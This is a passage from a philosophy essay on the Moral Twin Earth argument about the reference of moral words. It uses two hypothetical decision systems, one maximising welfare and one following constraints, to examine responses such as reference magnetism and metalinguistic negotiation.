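If the problem comes from building a whole moral theory into the meaning of "right", a naturalist could build in less. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, appeal instead to the roles that moral words play in ordinary moral opinion. Perhaps everyone who uses moral words accepts certain platitudes, and these are enough to identify the property that "right" refers to.

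Horgan and Timmons argue that they are not. Some platitudes are formal. One links moral words to each other, so that if an action is wrong, all things considered, then one ought not to do it. Another requires that if an action is right for one person, it is right for any similar person in similar circumstances. M and C both satisfy these platitudes. If option 1 yields the most welfare for one agent, it does so for a similar agent in a similar position, and the same holds for option 2 and the constraints.

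Other platitudes have more substance, such as that right actions contribute in some way to human flourishing or express equal concern and respect. These don't decide the matter either, because an advocate of M can point out that the total counts everyone's welfare equally, and an advocate of C can point out that the ban on deception protects everyone equally. Horgan and Timmons quote the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks such platitudes only show when we are dealing with moral reasons.

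The naturalist could exclude C by adding a stronger claim, for instance that right actions always produce the most welfare. But System R and many people reject that claim, and a definition that included it would be chauvinistic again, because it would imply that they weren't using "right" in the ordinary sense. Too many properties fit a definition that contains only what everyone accepts, so any definition that singles out one property will exclude some of the people who seem to be taking part in the argument.

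Horgan and Timmons raise the same dilemma for a proposal Railton made in 1993. He suggested writing a "job description" for a normative word, covering its part in guiding action and emotion and its links to other words. The word would refer to whatever natural property does the job. He also suggested that the reference need not be rigid, so a different property might do the job in other circumstances. Horgan and Timmons reply that this flexibility doesn't help. If the job description includes Tc, any property that does the job must conform to Tc, and the Martians are still excluded. If it includes no moral theory, the word's reference is still indeterminate.

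They do not rule out a set of platitudes that is specific enough to fit only one property and still acceptable to everyone. They conclude only that failure is "probably inevitable", but the naturalist would have to produce such a set.

### How far the argument reaches

On a narrow reading, the argument refutes only versions of naturalism that rely on a causal theory of reference. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the essence of the objection is that causal theories are plausible for names and natural kind terms but implausible for moral words. A naturalist who explains the reference of moral words in some other way would then avoid the objection.

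In *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons also use the example against Jackson, who doesn't rely on a causal theory. They describe their method as a recipe that works against virtually any naturalist version of moral realism. *Moral Kombat* explains how such a recipe goes. The critic first finds the local facts about a community that, according to the theory, give its moral words their meaning, and then imagines an otherwise similar community where those facts differ. Against Jackson, the critic imagines a community whose moral opinions would develop differently under debate.

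The argument can also be made against views on which moral words refer to non-natural properties. McPherson presents Moral Twin Earth as a challenge to normative realism as such. Suppose a non-naturalist held that "right" refers to a non-natural property because our intuitions respond to that property. A critic could imagine people whose intuitions respond to a different non-natural property and ask whether they would disagree with us.

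Sean Holland extended the argument to realists who compare goodness to colour and explain it by the responses things produce in us. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replies that the extended argument works only against theories that explain moral value directly by such responses. He argues that it doesn't work for more basic notions such as harm and benefit, which a realist could use to build an account of morality.

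The recipe works only against a theory on which two populations could give a word the same practical role and still use it to refer to different things. Many naturalists hold such a theory, and some non-naturalists may. Realists reject such theories if they think that the practical role itself fixes the reference, or that a single property attracts the reference of every word with that role. The argument therefore doesn't show that there are no moral facts, or even that moral facts aren't natural.

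### The argument applied to W and R

Systems W and R fit the pattern closely because further reflection would not make them converge, and Horgan and Timmons assume the same about humans and Martians. By premise 1, "right" refers to M when W uses it and to C when R does. When W asserts that option 1 is right and R denies it, premise 3 implies that they do not genuinely disagree. If they do genuinely disagree, premise 1 is false, and Boyd's condition gives the wrong account of what their words refer to.

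The judgement that they disagree depends on what each system does with its verdict, which the example has so far left open. Suppose "right" were only a label that the systems attached to options in a report, and no choice or criticism followed from it. W's label would mark the option with the most welfare, and R's would mark the options that break no constraint. There would be no more disagreement than there is with islanders who have swapped "red" and "green". To match Moral Twin Earth, the word must have the same practical role in both systems. W must choose option 1 because it judges that option right, advise others to choose it and criticise those who don't, and R must do the same with option 2.

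## The view that both systems refer to the same thing

Suppose that Systems W and R use "right" for the same property, whatever it is. W believes that option 1 has this property and option 2 lacks it, and R believes the reverse. If only one option has it, the system that favors that option is correct about both options and the other system is wrong about both. If both options have it, or neither does, each system is wrong about one option. At least one system therefore has a false moral belief, even though no evidence or reflection would lead that system to give it up.

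In *Realism, Metasemantics, and Risk*, Dunaway (2021) calls a word semantically stable if it refers to the same property in communities that use it differently. Colour words are not stable. If English speakers had also applied "red" to some slightly orange shades, the word would have referred to a slightly different colour, and those speakers would not have been wrong about anything. "Ought" seems to be stable, since people who say that one ought to keep all one's money for oneself appear to be referring to the same property as we do and saying something false about it.

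Moral Twin Earth gives realists a reason to want "right" to be stable, but they still have to explain how it could be stable. Mark Schroeder calls the general difficulty the Common Subject Problem. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 2021 paper, no property looks like a good candidate for the shared subject of all moral claims.

### Reference magnetism

One explanation relies on reference magnetism, an idea from David Lewis. It holds that some properties are easier to refer to because they mark deeper divisions in reality, so words used differently can still refer to the same one. Suppose a community applies "star" to every bright point in the night sky, including Venus. Being a bright point in the night sky fits this use perfectly. Shining by nuclear fusion fits it a little less well but marks a deeper division in nature. If reference magnetism is true, the community's word may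 refer to bodies that shine by fusion, and its members would then be wrong to call Venus a star.

Mark van Roojen applied this idea to moral words in 2006, and Dunaway and McPherson defended it in 2016 as a solution to the Moral Twin Earth problem. As Dunaway explains the proposal, people who use "ought" in quite different ways could all refer to obligation if obligation is one of these deep properties and no other deep normative property is close to it.

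A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work for W and R. Each candidate property gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well it fits a system's use of "right" and one for its depth. The word refers to the candidate with the highest total. The candidates are M (most welfare), C (no constraint broken) and N, a deeper property that overlaps a good deal with both.

| Word | Candidate | Fit with use | Depth | Sum | Sum if N's depth is 0.4 |
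|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W's "right" | M | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| W's "right" | N | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| R's "right" | C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R's "right" | N | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If N's depth is 0.9, both words refer to N, although each system's use fits another property better, so the systems contradict each other about option 1. If N's depth is 0.4, W's word refers to M and R's word refers to C, and both verdicts on option 1 are true again. The reference changes at a depth of 0.5 because N then scores exactly 1.2.

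Nothing about either system changes between these two versions of the story, including its calculations, the sentences it asserts and the options it chooses. Someone who knew everything about W and R but not how deep N was could not tell whether they referred to the same thing. So anyone who gives this reply needs a metaphysical claim about N as well as an account of how people use moral words.

The result also depends on how much weight the rule gives to depth. If the rule multiplied each depth score by a weight before adding it to the fit score, N at its original depth would have the highest total only if the weight were above one third. N must also have no rival with a similar total. Suppose two properties had depth 0.9, one fitting W's use at 0.7 and R's at 0.6, and the other the reverse. Each system's word would refer to the deep property that better fit its own use, by 1.6 to 1.5, and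 the two words would again refer to different properties.

One traditional test of a moral property's depth is whether it has a short definition in terms of more basic natural properties. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023), in *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth*, notes that this test is notoriously unreliable for properties far removed from fundamental physics, and any natural property that could be rightness is presumably far removed from it.

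Reference magnetism has the important advantage of being a general theory of how predicates relate to properties, covering "star" as well as "right". Copp (2007), in *Referring to Moral Properties*, says that a naturalist must apply such a theory to moral words, because a theory made up for moral words alone would be ad hoc. But reference magnetism doesn't imply that any moral property is deep, so the realist has to argue for that separately. Some philosophers also object that a property's depth has no bearing on what anyone should choose.

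Dunaway raises another problem, which concerns knowledge. Reference magnetism keeps the reference of moral words stable only up to a point, so some changes in how a community uses them would change what they refer to. In his example, our "ought" refers to obligation, and people are obliged to give away 10 per cent of their income but not 25. In a slightly different community, "ought" refers to whatever would be best, including giving 25 per cent, whether or not people could realistically do it. Suzy accepts the sentence "It is not the case that one ought to give 25 per cent." Her belief is true in our community, but in the other she could accept the same sentence for the same reasons and believe something false.

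Speakers are unlikely to miss a shift in the reference of "red", because they know that it follows their community's use and can adjust. But a sensible person doesn't revise her moral beliefs just because her neighbours have begun to talk differently, so she could easily miss a shift in the reference of "ought". Dunaway sets out an argument that we therefore lack moral knowledge, since a belief that could easily have been false in this way isn't knowledge. The argument also assumes that such a shift could easily have happened, which is unlikely if N is so deep that only a drastic change in use would shift the reference.

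### Letting the practical role fix the reference

Other philosophers hold that a moral word's practical role settles what it refers to, so they don't need to rely on depth. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 2006 paper on the meaning of "ought", Ralph Wedgwood holds that normative words get their meaning from their role in practical reasoning or deliberation. Dunaway attributes to Wedgwood and Robert Williams the view that using "ought" with its normative role is enough to make it refer to obligation. On that view, what the word refers to doesn't depend on which actions people apply it to.

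Someone might find this view plausible by analogy with the word "and". Anyone who infers "A and B" from the two separate sentences, and infers each sentence from "A and B", means what we mean by "and", whatever else they believe. Perhaps anyone who uses "right" to settle what to do means what we mean by "right". If so, W and R refer to the same thing, because both use the word this way, even if their verdicts never match.

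Dunaway calls this view extreme because a word's role does not usually fix its reference by itself. Part of the role of "red" is to stand for a colour darker than orange and lighter than purple, but this alone doesn't make it refer to redness. It also matters that English speakers regularly apply the word to red things. He does not try to refute the view, and he points out that his own argument about knowledge gives realists a motive for accepting it. If the role alone fixes the reference of "ought", the reference can't shift while the role stays the same.

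The comparison with "and" also doesn't explain how the rule for "right" selects one property. The rules for "and" settle when "A and B" is true, given whether A and B are true. The rule for "right" is roughly to choose an option if one judges it right. W follows this rule when it applies "right" to options with M, and R follows it equally well when it applies the word to options with C. A defender of the theory could add that "right" refers to the property that makes an option correct to choose, so that both systems refer to that property. But this assumes that some property makes options correct to choose for both W and R, and R's opponents and W's opponents will not agree on which it is. A non-naturalist may be content to say that there is such a fact and that we have yet to discover it. A naturalist has to explain which natural facts could make it so, which is much the same problem as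 before.

### A shared function and Copp's reply

Naturalists can also keep Boyd's causal theory and look for a single property behind the different ones that regulate moral words on the two planets. Stamatiadis-Bréhier calls this the common functional role strategy and explains it with diets. Before the Age of Exploration, people in the Americas ate potatoes, maize, quinoa and game, among other things, while people in Southeast Asia ate rice, fish, greens and roots, but both diets met the same nutritional needs. Similarly, one society might follow whatever rules tend to produce the most welfare, and another might follow a list of basic duties such as keeping promises and making amends. If both codes satisfy human needs, satisfying human needs could be the property that regulates "right" in both societies.

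This strategy is consistent with Horgan and Timmons's stipulation that different properties regulate the word on the two planets. Both properties perform the same function, which is at a higher level than they are. The function can have causal influence because, depending on the theory, it either is identical to whatever performs it or inherits that thing's causal powers.

Naturalists have suggested several functions. Boyd suggests satisfying important human needs, Brink suggests contributing to well-being, and Copp suggests keeping society stable. In his first reply to Horgan and Timmons, *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth*, Copp (2000) argues that their example is no threat to moral naturalism. He calls his aim modest, since he thinks naturalism still has difficulty explaining the normativity of moral claims, that is, their authority over what people do.

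Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that Copp's attempts to escape their argument only show how serious a problem it poses. According to Dunaway, they stress, among other things, that critics can describe many other pairs of communities, which differ in something besides the properties that causally regulate their words. If the proposed function is stability, for example, a critic could imagine a society with a code of honour that keeps its families feuding for generations. People there use "right" to guide choice, praise and blame just as we do, but the actions they call right make their society less stable. A visitor who told them that a revenge killing was wrong would seem to disagree with them, although on this proposal their word might not refer to rightness.

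Horgan and Timmons also raise a version of their dilemma about platitudes against functional accounts, but Stamatiadis-Bréhier thinks the naturalist can avoid it. "Satisfying human needs" is a substantial description, but it leaves open whether people satisfy those needs best by maximising welfare or by respecting constraints.

His own objection starts from that openness. If one code meets human needs better than the other, both societies are talking about needs, and the society with the worse code can discover its mistake. But both codes might meet those needs perfectly. Species with differently organised brains can all have vision, and if moral properties are functional, it seems likely that they too can be perfectly realised in more than one way. The two societies would then refer to the same thing, but no amount of inquiry would bring them to agree, and neither would have to give up its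 code.

This result is rather odd when applied to the table of options. If M and C each fulfil the function perfectly, and having either is enough to make an option right, options 1 and 2 are both right. Each system is then correct about the option it chooses and wrong only in denying that the other option is right. The systems disagree, as the realist wanted, but the realist has no grounds for preferring either choice. Stamatiadis-Bréhier says a realism of this kind accepts the same moral truths as relativism, though it explains them by natural facts rather than by each society's commitments. He admits that a realist could accept this, but thinks most would not want to.

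To avoid this problem, the naturalist has to show that only one moral code can fulfil the function perfectly. Ned Block points out that some conceivable things are physically impossible, such as making a mind out of blue cheese. The laws of nature may similarly prevent some moral codes from meeting human needs. Copp adds that all societies share certain fundamental needs, which excludes many codes. But whether these limits leave exactly one code is a disputed empirical question about human beings and their circumstances. The naturalist could exclude the remaining rivals by declaring one moral theory correct, but then the account of reference would depend on a contested moral claim. Appealing to depth would not help if a property's depth is measured by how well it performs the function, because all the properties that perform it perfectly would be equally deep.

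The case for saying that human needs regulate R's use of "right" also depends on circumstances that happen to hold now. Even if C satisfies those needs at present, R checks its options against a list of constraints, not against anyone's needs. If circumstances changed so that the constraints no longer served human needs, R would still call an option right if it violated no constraint. Its use of the word would then track C rather than the function of satisfying needs.

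### Moral kinds in place of natural kinds

Sayre-McCord changes a different part of Boyd's theory. He keeps the idea that a word like "water" refers to the kind of thing its users have been responding to. But any two samples belong to many kinds. Two buckets of liquid may both be drinkable but have been collected at different times of day. We think "water" refers to H2O because we use chemistry to determine which similarities matter. He argues that for "good" and "right", we use the best moral theory instead.

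The actions that Earthlings call right could therefore have nothing of scientific interest in common with those that Twin Earthlings call right, and all of them could still belong to one moral kind. The two groups would refer to the same thing if their use of "right" responded to that kind in the appropriate way. Ignorance, ideology and self-interest could still lead them to misapply the word. The theory also doesn't guarantee that every moral word refers to something. Jeremy Bentham called talk of natural rights "nonsense upon stilts", and on Sayre-McCord's view he could have been correct, just as chemists were correct to conclude that "phlogiston" referred to nothing.

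This explains well why followers of Rawls, utilitarians and egalitarians all seem to be discussing justice. We assume their criteria grew out of responses to the same moral kind. But Sayre-McCord does not think every community with a word for guiding action is talking about the same thing as we are. He imagines people who apply "justice" only to whatever conforms to their existing social rules, though neither the rules nor what conforms to them is even approximately just. He thinks these people are talking about social approval. We would still disagree with them about what should guide action, but not about justice.

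He offers a test for less extreme cases. Suppose some people apply "gold" to whatever glitters. They might be referring to gold and using glitter as a rough guide to it. But if they would keep using the word the same way after learning what the glittering things were made of, that is substantial evidence that it refers only to what glitters. Similarly, the evidence for moral words is whether people would apply them differently after learning more about the moral significance of what they have been judging.

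W and R do badly on this test because further reflection would not change either system's verdicts. W is like someone who has learned all the chemistry and still calls every glittering thing gold. Sayre-McCord accepts that if hedonism is the correct account of value, people whose use of "good" responds to something other than pleasure do not mean what we mean by it, whatever part the word plays in their choices. By the same reasoning, if the best moral theory identifies rightness with M, R would also fail to refer to rightness, because its use of "right" responds to C. The two systems would refer to the same thing only if the best theory recognised a broader kind that both were responding to.

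On this view, whether W and R share a subject is partly a moral question. According to Camil Golub's abstract on PhilArchive, some other naturalists hold a similar view, treating questions about the reference of normative words as at least partly normative. W and R would therefore find it hard to settle whether they disagree. If W took its own theory to be the best one, it would conclude that R was not talking about rightness, and R could conclude the same about W. Sayre-McCord admits he is optimistic that normative theory can get at what is really significant. His account of reference depends on that optimism, because without a best moral theory nothing groups the samples into kinds.

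### Väyrynen's escape

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen argues that Boyd never needed to change his theory. Boyd holds that a word refers to a property only if its users have enough access to that property for their knowledge of it to grow. Väyrynen asks what would happen if people on the two planets kept reasoning about what is good, without interference from bias or accident. If their views converged, the natural explanation would be that the same property had always regulated both words and that the two groups had held rival theories of it. Boyd's theory would then fit the judgement that both words refer to the same thing.

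If their views did not come together, at most one planet was on course for the truth about goodness. Something must explain why the other failed, and Väyrynen considers three explanations:

- "Good" may play a different role in the two communities, but the judgement that they share a reference depended heavily on its playing the same role.
- One community may have started with too many false beliefs about goodness. This would be surprising, because members of both communities encounter actions with the consequentialist property and actions with the deontological one, whereas nobody on Putnam's Earth had ever come across XYZ.
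- One community may reason by methods that are unreliable about goodness, but those methods may be perfectly reliable about something else, which would then be a better candidate for what its word refers to.

Väyrynen says that in each case it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same thing, and the objection to Boyd requires this to be clear.

He also considers communities that improve together on the actions both theories approve, but continue to differ about the rest. He replies that they would still disagree about some moral facts concerning the actions both approve. If option 3 yielded the most welfare and broke no constraint, W and R would both call it right. But W would add that it would not be right if another option yielded more welfare, and R would deny this. At least one of them is therefore missing some moral truths about option 3.

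The argument protects Boyd from a counterexample, but it gives no reason to think that W and R refer to the same thing. By stipulation, W and R do not converge, so they are among the cases in which Väyrynen finds the reference unclear. This may not persuade someone who is confident that W and R disagree. People who hear Putnam and Nozick argue about welfare spending usually take them to disagree without first asking whether the two would ever have agreed.

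### Moral speakers who would not disagree with us

The realist does not have to show that everyone with a moral vocabulary is talking about the same thing as we are. Dunaway's chapter *Failures of Stability* argues that some communities could use words in a moral role and apply them differently from us without substantively disagreeing with us. In the usual Moral Twin Earth cases, the two sides accept different theories of what makes actions right, but communities can also differ in the other roles they give their moral words.

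In his 2021 paper, Dunaway describes a community that values everything we value but does not restrict "ought" to actions that people are able to perform. Its members say that one ought to end a large famine single-handedly, which we would not say, because nobody can. They also use "ought" to settle what to do, so they have to conclude that they regularly fail to do what they ought. Even so, they need not differ from us about what makes an action obligatory. They and we could agree that ending the famine has the property they are talking about but lacks the one we are talking about.

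If Dunaway is right, theories on which the role alone fixes the reference of "ought" wrongly imply that this community refers to obligation. Reference magnetism can allow for such cases, because a large enough difference in use can outweigh a difference in depth.

W and R may differ in this way as well as in their moral theories. Many options can satisfy every constraint, but usually only one produces the most welfare. R might therefore use "right" to mean roughly "permitted", while W uses it to mean roughly "the thing to do". If so, they may not contradict each other when W denies that option 2 is right and R says it is, since an option can be permitted without being the thing to do. Their conflict over option 1 is harder to explain this way, because W recommends an option that R forbids.

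## The view that they refer to different things and still disagree

Suppose W's "right" refers to M and R's refers to C, so that both verdicts on option 1 are true. Several philosophers would accept this and still hold that W and R disagree. They deny premise 3 of the Moral Twin Earth argument, that people whose moral words refer to different properties do not genuinely disagree.

People often express a disagreement without contradicting each other. In *Moral Kombat*, Edward Elliott and Jessica Isserow give the example of Kano, who has told Sonya that their match will start the next time it rains. He sees storm clouds in the east and says, "The match will begin soon." Sonya shakes her head and says, "The wind is blowing from the West." Both statements could be true, for instance if there are also rain clouds in the west that neither has noticed. But Sonya still disagrees with Kano, since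 she thinks the clouds he has seen are moving away.

Plunkett and Sundell make the same point with a helium atom. One speaker says that its nucleus has one proton, and another replies that it has two. On a familiar theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true of a nucleus with two protons. The speakers still disagree, because one believes that the nucleus has exactly one proton and the other believes that it has exactly two.

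Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute canonical if what the speakers literally say conflicts. Horgan and Timmons infer from the disagreement between people on the two planets that their moral words have the same meaning, which follows only if the dispute is canonical. If the dispute between W and R is not canonical, the two systems must conflict in some other way. They can't be disagreeing about facts like the weather or the number of protons, because they already agree on those.

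### Conflicting theories behind the words

Elliott and Isserow defend analytic naturalism, a view of the same kind as Jackson's moral functionalism. On this view, "right" means, roughly, whatever best fits the role that people's largely unspoken theory of morality gives to rightness. The theory links rightness to things like motivation, blame and reasons for acting. The property that fits the role best may not fit it perfectly, so the theory can contain mistakes, and people can reject some of it and still be talking about rightness.

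Elliott and Isserow grant that people on two planets could have theories different enough for "obligatory" to refer to different properties. Sonya, from one planet, says "Giving to charity is obligatory", and Kano, from the other, says "Giving to charity is not obligatory". Both statements are true. But Horgan and Timmons's story also requires the two theories to connect with the rest of life in similar ways, because otherwise nobody would think that Sonya and Kano disagree. If people on Kano's planet called an action "right" only when it involved strenuous exercise, and expected "obligatory" actions to build muscle, we would conclude that they were talking about fitness.

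According to Elliott and Isserow, this resemblance produces the conflict. Sonya thinks that obligations give people especially weighty reasons to act, apart from self-interest, so she concludes that there are usually weighty reasons of this kind to give to charity. Kano thinks the same about whatever his word refers to. He also thinks that giving to charity lacks that property, so he concludes that there are usually no such reasons. Their conclusions contradict each other, and neither contains the word "obligatory". Elliott and Isserow argue that even people with no moral concepts could understand both conclusions. A society of purely economic agents, for example, could weigh reasons of different kinds against each other without having thought about morality.

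Sonya and Kano can disagree in this way even if they misunderstand each other. Suppose Kano says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, and Sonya later learns that "conscious" on his planet means "able to speak". She misunderstood him, but they still disagree, because some conscious beings can speak and she thinks it is wrong to torture them. But if he says it is fine to torture puppies, and "torture" turns out to mean "play with", their dispute was merely verbal.

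Elliott and Isserow also answer the charge that naturalism would leave the inhabitants of the two planets unable to understand each other. To understand her own theory, Sonya has to know how it relates certain properties to one another and to the non-moral world. She can then understand Kano's theory as one that relates a set of properties in somewhat different ways, without accepting it or belonging to his community.

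This explains many disputes between human communities well, since their moral theories include all sorts of assumptions about people. It is harder to apply to W and R. W thinks there is most reason to choose option 1, and R thinks there is most reason to choose option 2, but these claims may not contradict each other, because the two systems might also use "reason" to refer to different things. Elliott and Isserow consider a version of this problem in which all of the two sides' normative words differ in reference. They reply that the two normative theories must still connect with the non-normative world in similar ways, and will therefore probably include conflicting claims about that world.

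But W and R could settle any conflict of that kind. Suppose each system believes that every well-informed agent would choose the options it calls right. Both beliefs are false, since W and R are both well informed and choose differently. Each system could discover this and give up its belief, and they would still argue about option 1. Elliott and Isserow's explanation therefore doesn't seem to cover a dispute that would continue after both sides had corrected every mistake about the non-normative world.

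### What speakers use a word to talk about

Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, relies on the difference between what a word refers to and what a speaker uses it to refer to. Someone at a party can use "the man drinking a martini" to talk about a man who is actually drinking water. If the listeners understand who the speaker has in mind, they can disagree about that man.

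Geirsson imagines visitors from Earth arguing at length with Twin Earthers about how to limit access to groundwater. They agree on a brilliant plan, and then find out that the liquid on Twin Earth is XYZ, not H2O. Nobody would say that their argument had been meaningless or that the plan was worthless. The visitors' word "water" refers to H2O, but they had used it to talk about the liquid in the ground on Twin Earth. Geirsson concludes that genuine disagreement requires only that people use their words to refer to the same thing, even if the words themselves have different references.

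He seems right about the groundwater, but the same explanation doesn't work for W and R. The visitors and the Twin Earthers disagree about what to do with a liquid they can all point to. W and R can also both talk about option 1, but the problem concerns what they say about it. If both used "right" to talk about M, they would agree that option 1 is right, because both know that it yields the most welfare. If both used it to talk about C, they would agree that option 1 is not right. They could disagree only if both used it to talk about some other property, and then we would need to know what that property was and how both systems came to talk about it.

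Geirsson also points out that reference is only part of the meaning of a word like "water". On Putnam's account, its meaning also includes its being a mass noun, its standing for a liquid, and the stereotype of something colourless and tasteless. All of these are the same on both planets. Moral words on Earth and Moral Twin Earth might similarly share enough of their meaning for people to disagree. But the two Oscars share just as much and don't disagree about water, so an overlap in meaning is not enough. W and R do share the practical role of "right", which may be more promising, but someone still has to explain how that puts them in conflict.

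Geirsson thinks Boyd's realism fails for a different reason. Suppose someone from Earth had moved to Twin Earth in 1750. XYZ would then have regulated that person's use of "water", so on Boyd's theory the word would have come to refer to XYZ. Putnam held that an Earth speaker's word would still refer to H2O. Geirsson argues that Boyd has given up rigid reference, and that naturalists need it if they want to identify goodness with a natural property the way chemists identified water with H2O.

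### Metalinguistic negotiation

Plunkett and Sundell argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because each recommends their own way of using it. Suppose two cooks taste the same chilli, and one says that it is spicy while the other says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but no rule determines how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. Each cook applies a different threshold and speaks truly by that threshold. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once they agree to call a dish "spicy", so each has a reason to want the other to adopt the same threshold. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to argue about how they ought to use it.

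Their more serious example is a policy debate in which one speaker says that waterboarding is torture and another denies it. The first follows the United Nations in applying the word to acts that inflict severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The second follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which limited the word to acts causing pain that rises to the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. If each speaker's definition settles what that speaker's word refers to, both statements may be true. The two may even agree about everything that waterboarding does to a prisoner. But they still have something well worth arguing about, because whether a practice counts as torture matters in moral and legal debates, and refusing to call waterboarding torture suggests that there is nothing seriously wrong with it.

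W and R could be doing something similar. Suppose they advise the same organisation, whose staff carry out the options that the systems call right, praise people who choose those options and criticise people who don't. When W says that option 1 is right, it truly states that the option has M, and it also recommends that the organisation use "right" for options with M. By denying that option 1 is right, R recommends using the word for options with C. The organisation cannot follow both recommendations when an option has only one of the two properties.

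Plunkett and Sundell describe Moral Twin Earth in much the same way. Suppose that "morally right" means roughly "maximising overall utility" on Earth and "conforming to Kant's categorical imperative" on Moral Twin Earth. When an Earthling and a Twin Earther argue about whether a well-meant lie is morally right, they may be disagreeing about which of the two concepts people should use to decide how to treat others and what to hold them responsible for. Plunkett and Sundell do not insist that this account is correct. They want to show that shared meaning cannot be inferred from disagreement alone, and the torture example is enough to make that plausible.

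### Does the word matter?

People who argue about right and wrong rarely think they are arguing about vocabulary. As Elliott and Isserow observe, Sonya cares that Kano fails to recognise the important reasons for giving to charity, and doesn't much care what people on Kano's planet mean by their words.

Plunkett and Sundell reply that we can't expect ordinary speakers to have intuitions about such fine linguistic distinctions. They also distinguish the topic of a dispute from the reason for having it. A couple might argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Similarly, people might argue about how to use "right" because they have to decide how to live.

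To test this, suppose the organisation announces that its staff will now carry out whatever options W and R call "approved" and ignore the word "right". If W cared about the word itself, it would go on arguing about "right". More likely, it would let R use "right" however R wanted and start arguing that only options with M should count as "approved". Plunkett and Sundell can accept this, since they say the parties disagree about which concept should play a certain role. But it suggests that the word is only a means to an end. Expressivists, for example, locate the conflict directly in the parties' attitudes or plans.

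The metalinguistic account faces a harder case when the parties share no practice. Suppose W and R advise different organisations and neither knows the other exists. Many people would say they still disagree about option 1, even though they can't be negotiating over a word. Plunkett and Sundell answer that the disagreement exists before the negotiation starts. Before they meet, the Earthling and the Twin Earther already have incompatible views about which concept should guide people's lives.

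Whether the views are incompatible depends on how widely they apply. If W thinks only that M should guide its own organisation, and R thinks only that C should guide the other one, each can have what it wants. They conflict if at least one of them has a view about how everyone should choose. Moral views often apply to everyone, so Plunkett and Sundell's answer will often work. But it relies on a disagreement about how to live, which the parties would have even if they never used the word "right" with each other.

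### The problem of "should"

The claim that people *should* use "right" for M contains another normative word, and W and R may use that word for different properties too. Suppose their organisation makes 100 decisions a year. In 90 of them, the option with the most welfare breaks no constraint. In each of the other ten, that option breaks one constraint and yields four more units of welfare than the best option that breaks none. Using "right" for M instead of C therefore gains the organisation 40 units of welfare a year and leads it to break ten constraints. W says that the organisation should use the word for M, and R says that it shouldn't. If W's "should" tracks welfare and R's tracks the constraints, both are again speaking truly, and neither disputes the figures, so the same difficulty arises as in their argument about option 1.

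Plunkett and Sundell recognise this difficulty. They distinguish basic normative terms, whose meaning nobody can explain using other normative terms, from non-basic ones such as "torture". If "should" is basic, people can't argue about how they should use the word without using it. They therefore allow that genuine disagreements involving basic terms may have to be canonical, which would require the parties to mean the same thing by those terms. They add that philosophers haven't settled which terms are basic, and that many have applied arguments from disagreement to terms that clearly aren't basic.

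This matters for W and R because they use "right" to settle what to do, so the word is at least close to basic for them. Metalinguistic negotiation can explain their dispute if they share some other normative word, such as "should". If they share none, the explanation has to rely on a conflict that doesn't depend on what their words mean.

Some philosophers, such as Amie Thomasson in her "easy ontology", interpret certain disputes in metaphysics as metalinguistic negotiations, in which people who seem to disagree about what exists are really recommending concepts to each other. Suarez (2026) uses a new thought experiment in *A Second‐Order Moral Twin‐Earth* to argue that this approach can't explain metaethical disputes about whether there are objective normative facts. According to Suarez, the two positions in the thought experiment clearly disagree, but their commitments prevent us from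 translating their dispute into one about concepts.

Suppose a realist argues with a nihilist, who thinks there are no facts about what anyone ought to do. The nihilist can't consistently claim that people ought, as a matter of fact, to adopt the nihilist's concepts. The nihilist might simply prefer those concepts, but the realist could come to share this preference, perhaps because the concepts were convenient, and they would still disagree about whether there are normative facts. If Suarez is right, disputes about torture could still be metalinguistic negotiations, but metalinguistic negotiation would not explain every disagreement about normative matters.

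### What a realist gives up

When two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and one gets $43 while the other gets $45, at least one of them has made a mistake, and both have a reason to check. Realists usually think of moral disagreement in this way, although some experiments suggest that people don't always infer a mistake from a moral disagreement. But if W and R refer to different properties, their verdicts on option 1 can both be true even though they disagree. The realist can still say that the two systems disagree, but can no longer conclude that one of them has a false belief about what is right.

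Where Elliott and Isserow's explanation applies, at least one side is mistaken, because two theories that make conflicting claims about the world can't both be entirely true. In a metalinguistic negotiation, neither side need be mistaken, and Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, uses this kind of explanation to defend relativism. Suppose members of two communities argue about whether it is wrong to eat animals. On her account, each may speak truly by their own community's moral standards while recommending those standards to the other. They may simply want to learn from each other, not to coordinate their behaviour. A realist who explains moral disagreement this way therefore gives no reason to prefer realism to relativism.

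Sodoma still thinks one side can be mistaken. Moral words have a function, and one community's standards may allow the words to fulfil it better than the other's. Someone who recommends the worse standards has made a mistake, even though what they literally say is true. If both sets of standards serve the function equally well, nobody has made a mistake of this kind. So a moral disagreement gives people some reason to reconsider their views, because one side may be mistaken, but it doesn't prove that either side is.

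A realist could go further and argue that there are objective facts about which concepts people should use. Plunkett and Sundell say their account allows for this. In a biology class, for instance, a botanist's use of "fruit", which includes tomatoes, is objectively better than a cook's, because the things it applies to belong together in nature. If there were a similar fact about "right", W or R would be mistaken about how to use the word. But the realist would then have to explain how both systems could refer to this fact when they argued about which concept they should use, which is the original problem about reference applied to "should".

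Critics of naturalism may not need to win the argument about disagreement. Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, says they can concede the point and use examples that involve only one person's moral judgements. He argues that causal theories of reference make false predictions about what would make such judgements true and how people could know they are true. A naturalist who had fully explained the disagreement between W and R would still have to defend the claim that W's statement "Option 1 is right" is true simply because option 1 yields the most welfare.

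## The view that they talk past each other

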